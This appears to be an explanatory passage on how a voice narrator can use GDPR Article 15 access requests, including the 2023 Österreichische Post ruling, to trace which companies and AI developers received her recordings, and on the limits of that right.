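A narrator may be able to get some information without suing. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it holds their personal data, which can include voice recordings. The company must provide a copy and explain why it uses the data, who has received it and, if it came from someone else, whatever the company knows about the source. The company normally has one month to reply, or up to three for complex requests.

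In 2019, a man used this right to ask Österreichische Post, an Austrian postal company, who had received his data. The company replied only that it offered data to business customers for marketing. In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must name the actual recipients if the person asks, unless it can't identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

A narrator could use this to follow her recordings from one company to the next. She would ask the client for a list of recipients, then send each of them the same request. If a developer admits to having her voice, she could also work backwards by asking where it got the recordings. With three companies in the chain, this would take about three months if each replied without an extension, or up to nine if each used the full extension.

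The right belongs to the narrator as an individual, so a recording firm can't use it to ask about its own files. It covers companies in the EU and only some outside it. She also has to know of at least one company to ask. If a developer stores thousands of voices under numbers instead of names, it may say it can't tell which is hers, and she may then have to provide a file name or a voice sample. If a company gives an incomplete answer, she would have to challenge it through a regulator or a court.

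Copies stolen from a client are harder to follow. A thief has signed no agreement and won't answer an access request, and the client may not know who has the files. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people about a breach of their personal data if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A narrator could learn from such a notice that copies exist outside the client's control, but not where they are.
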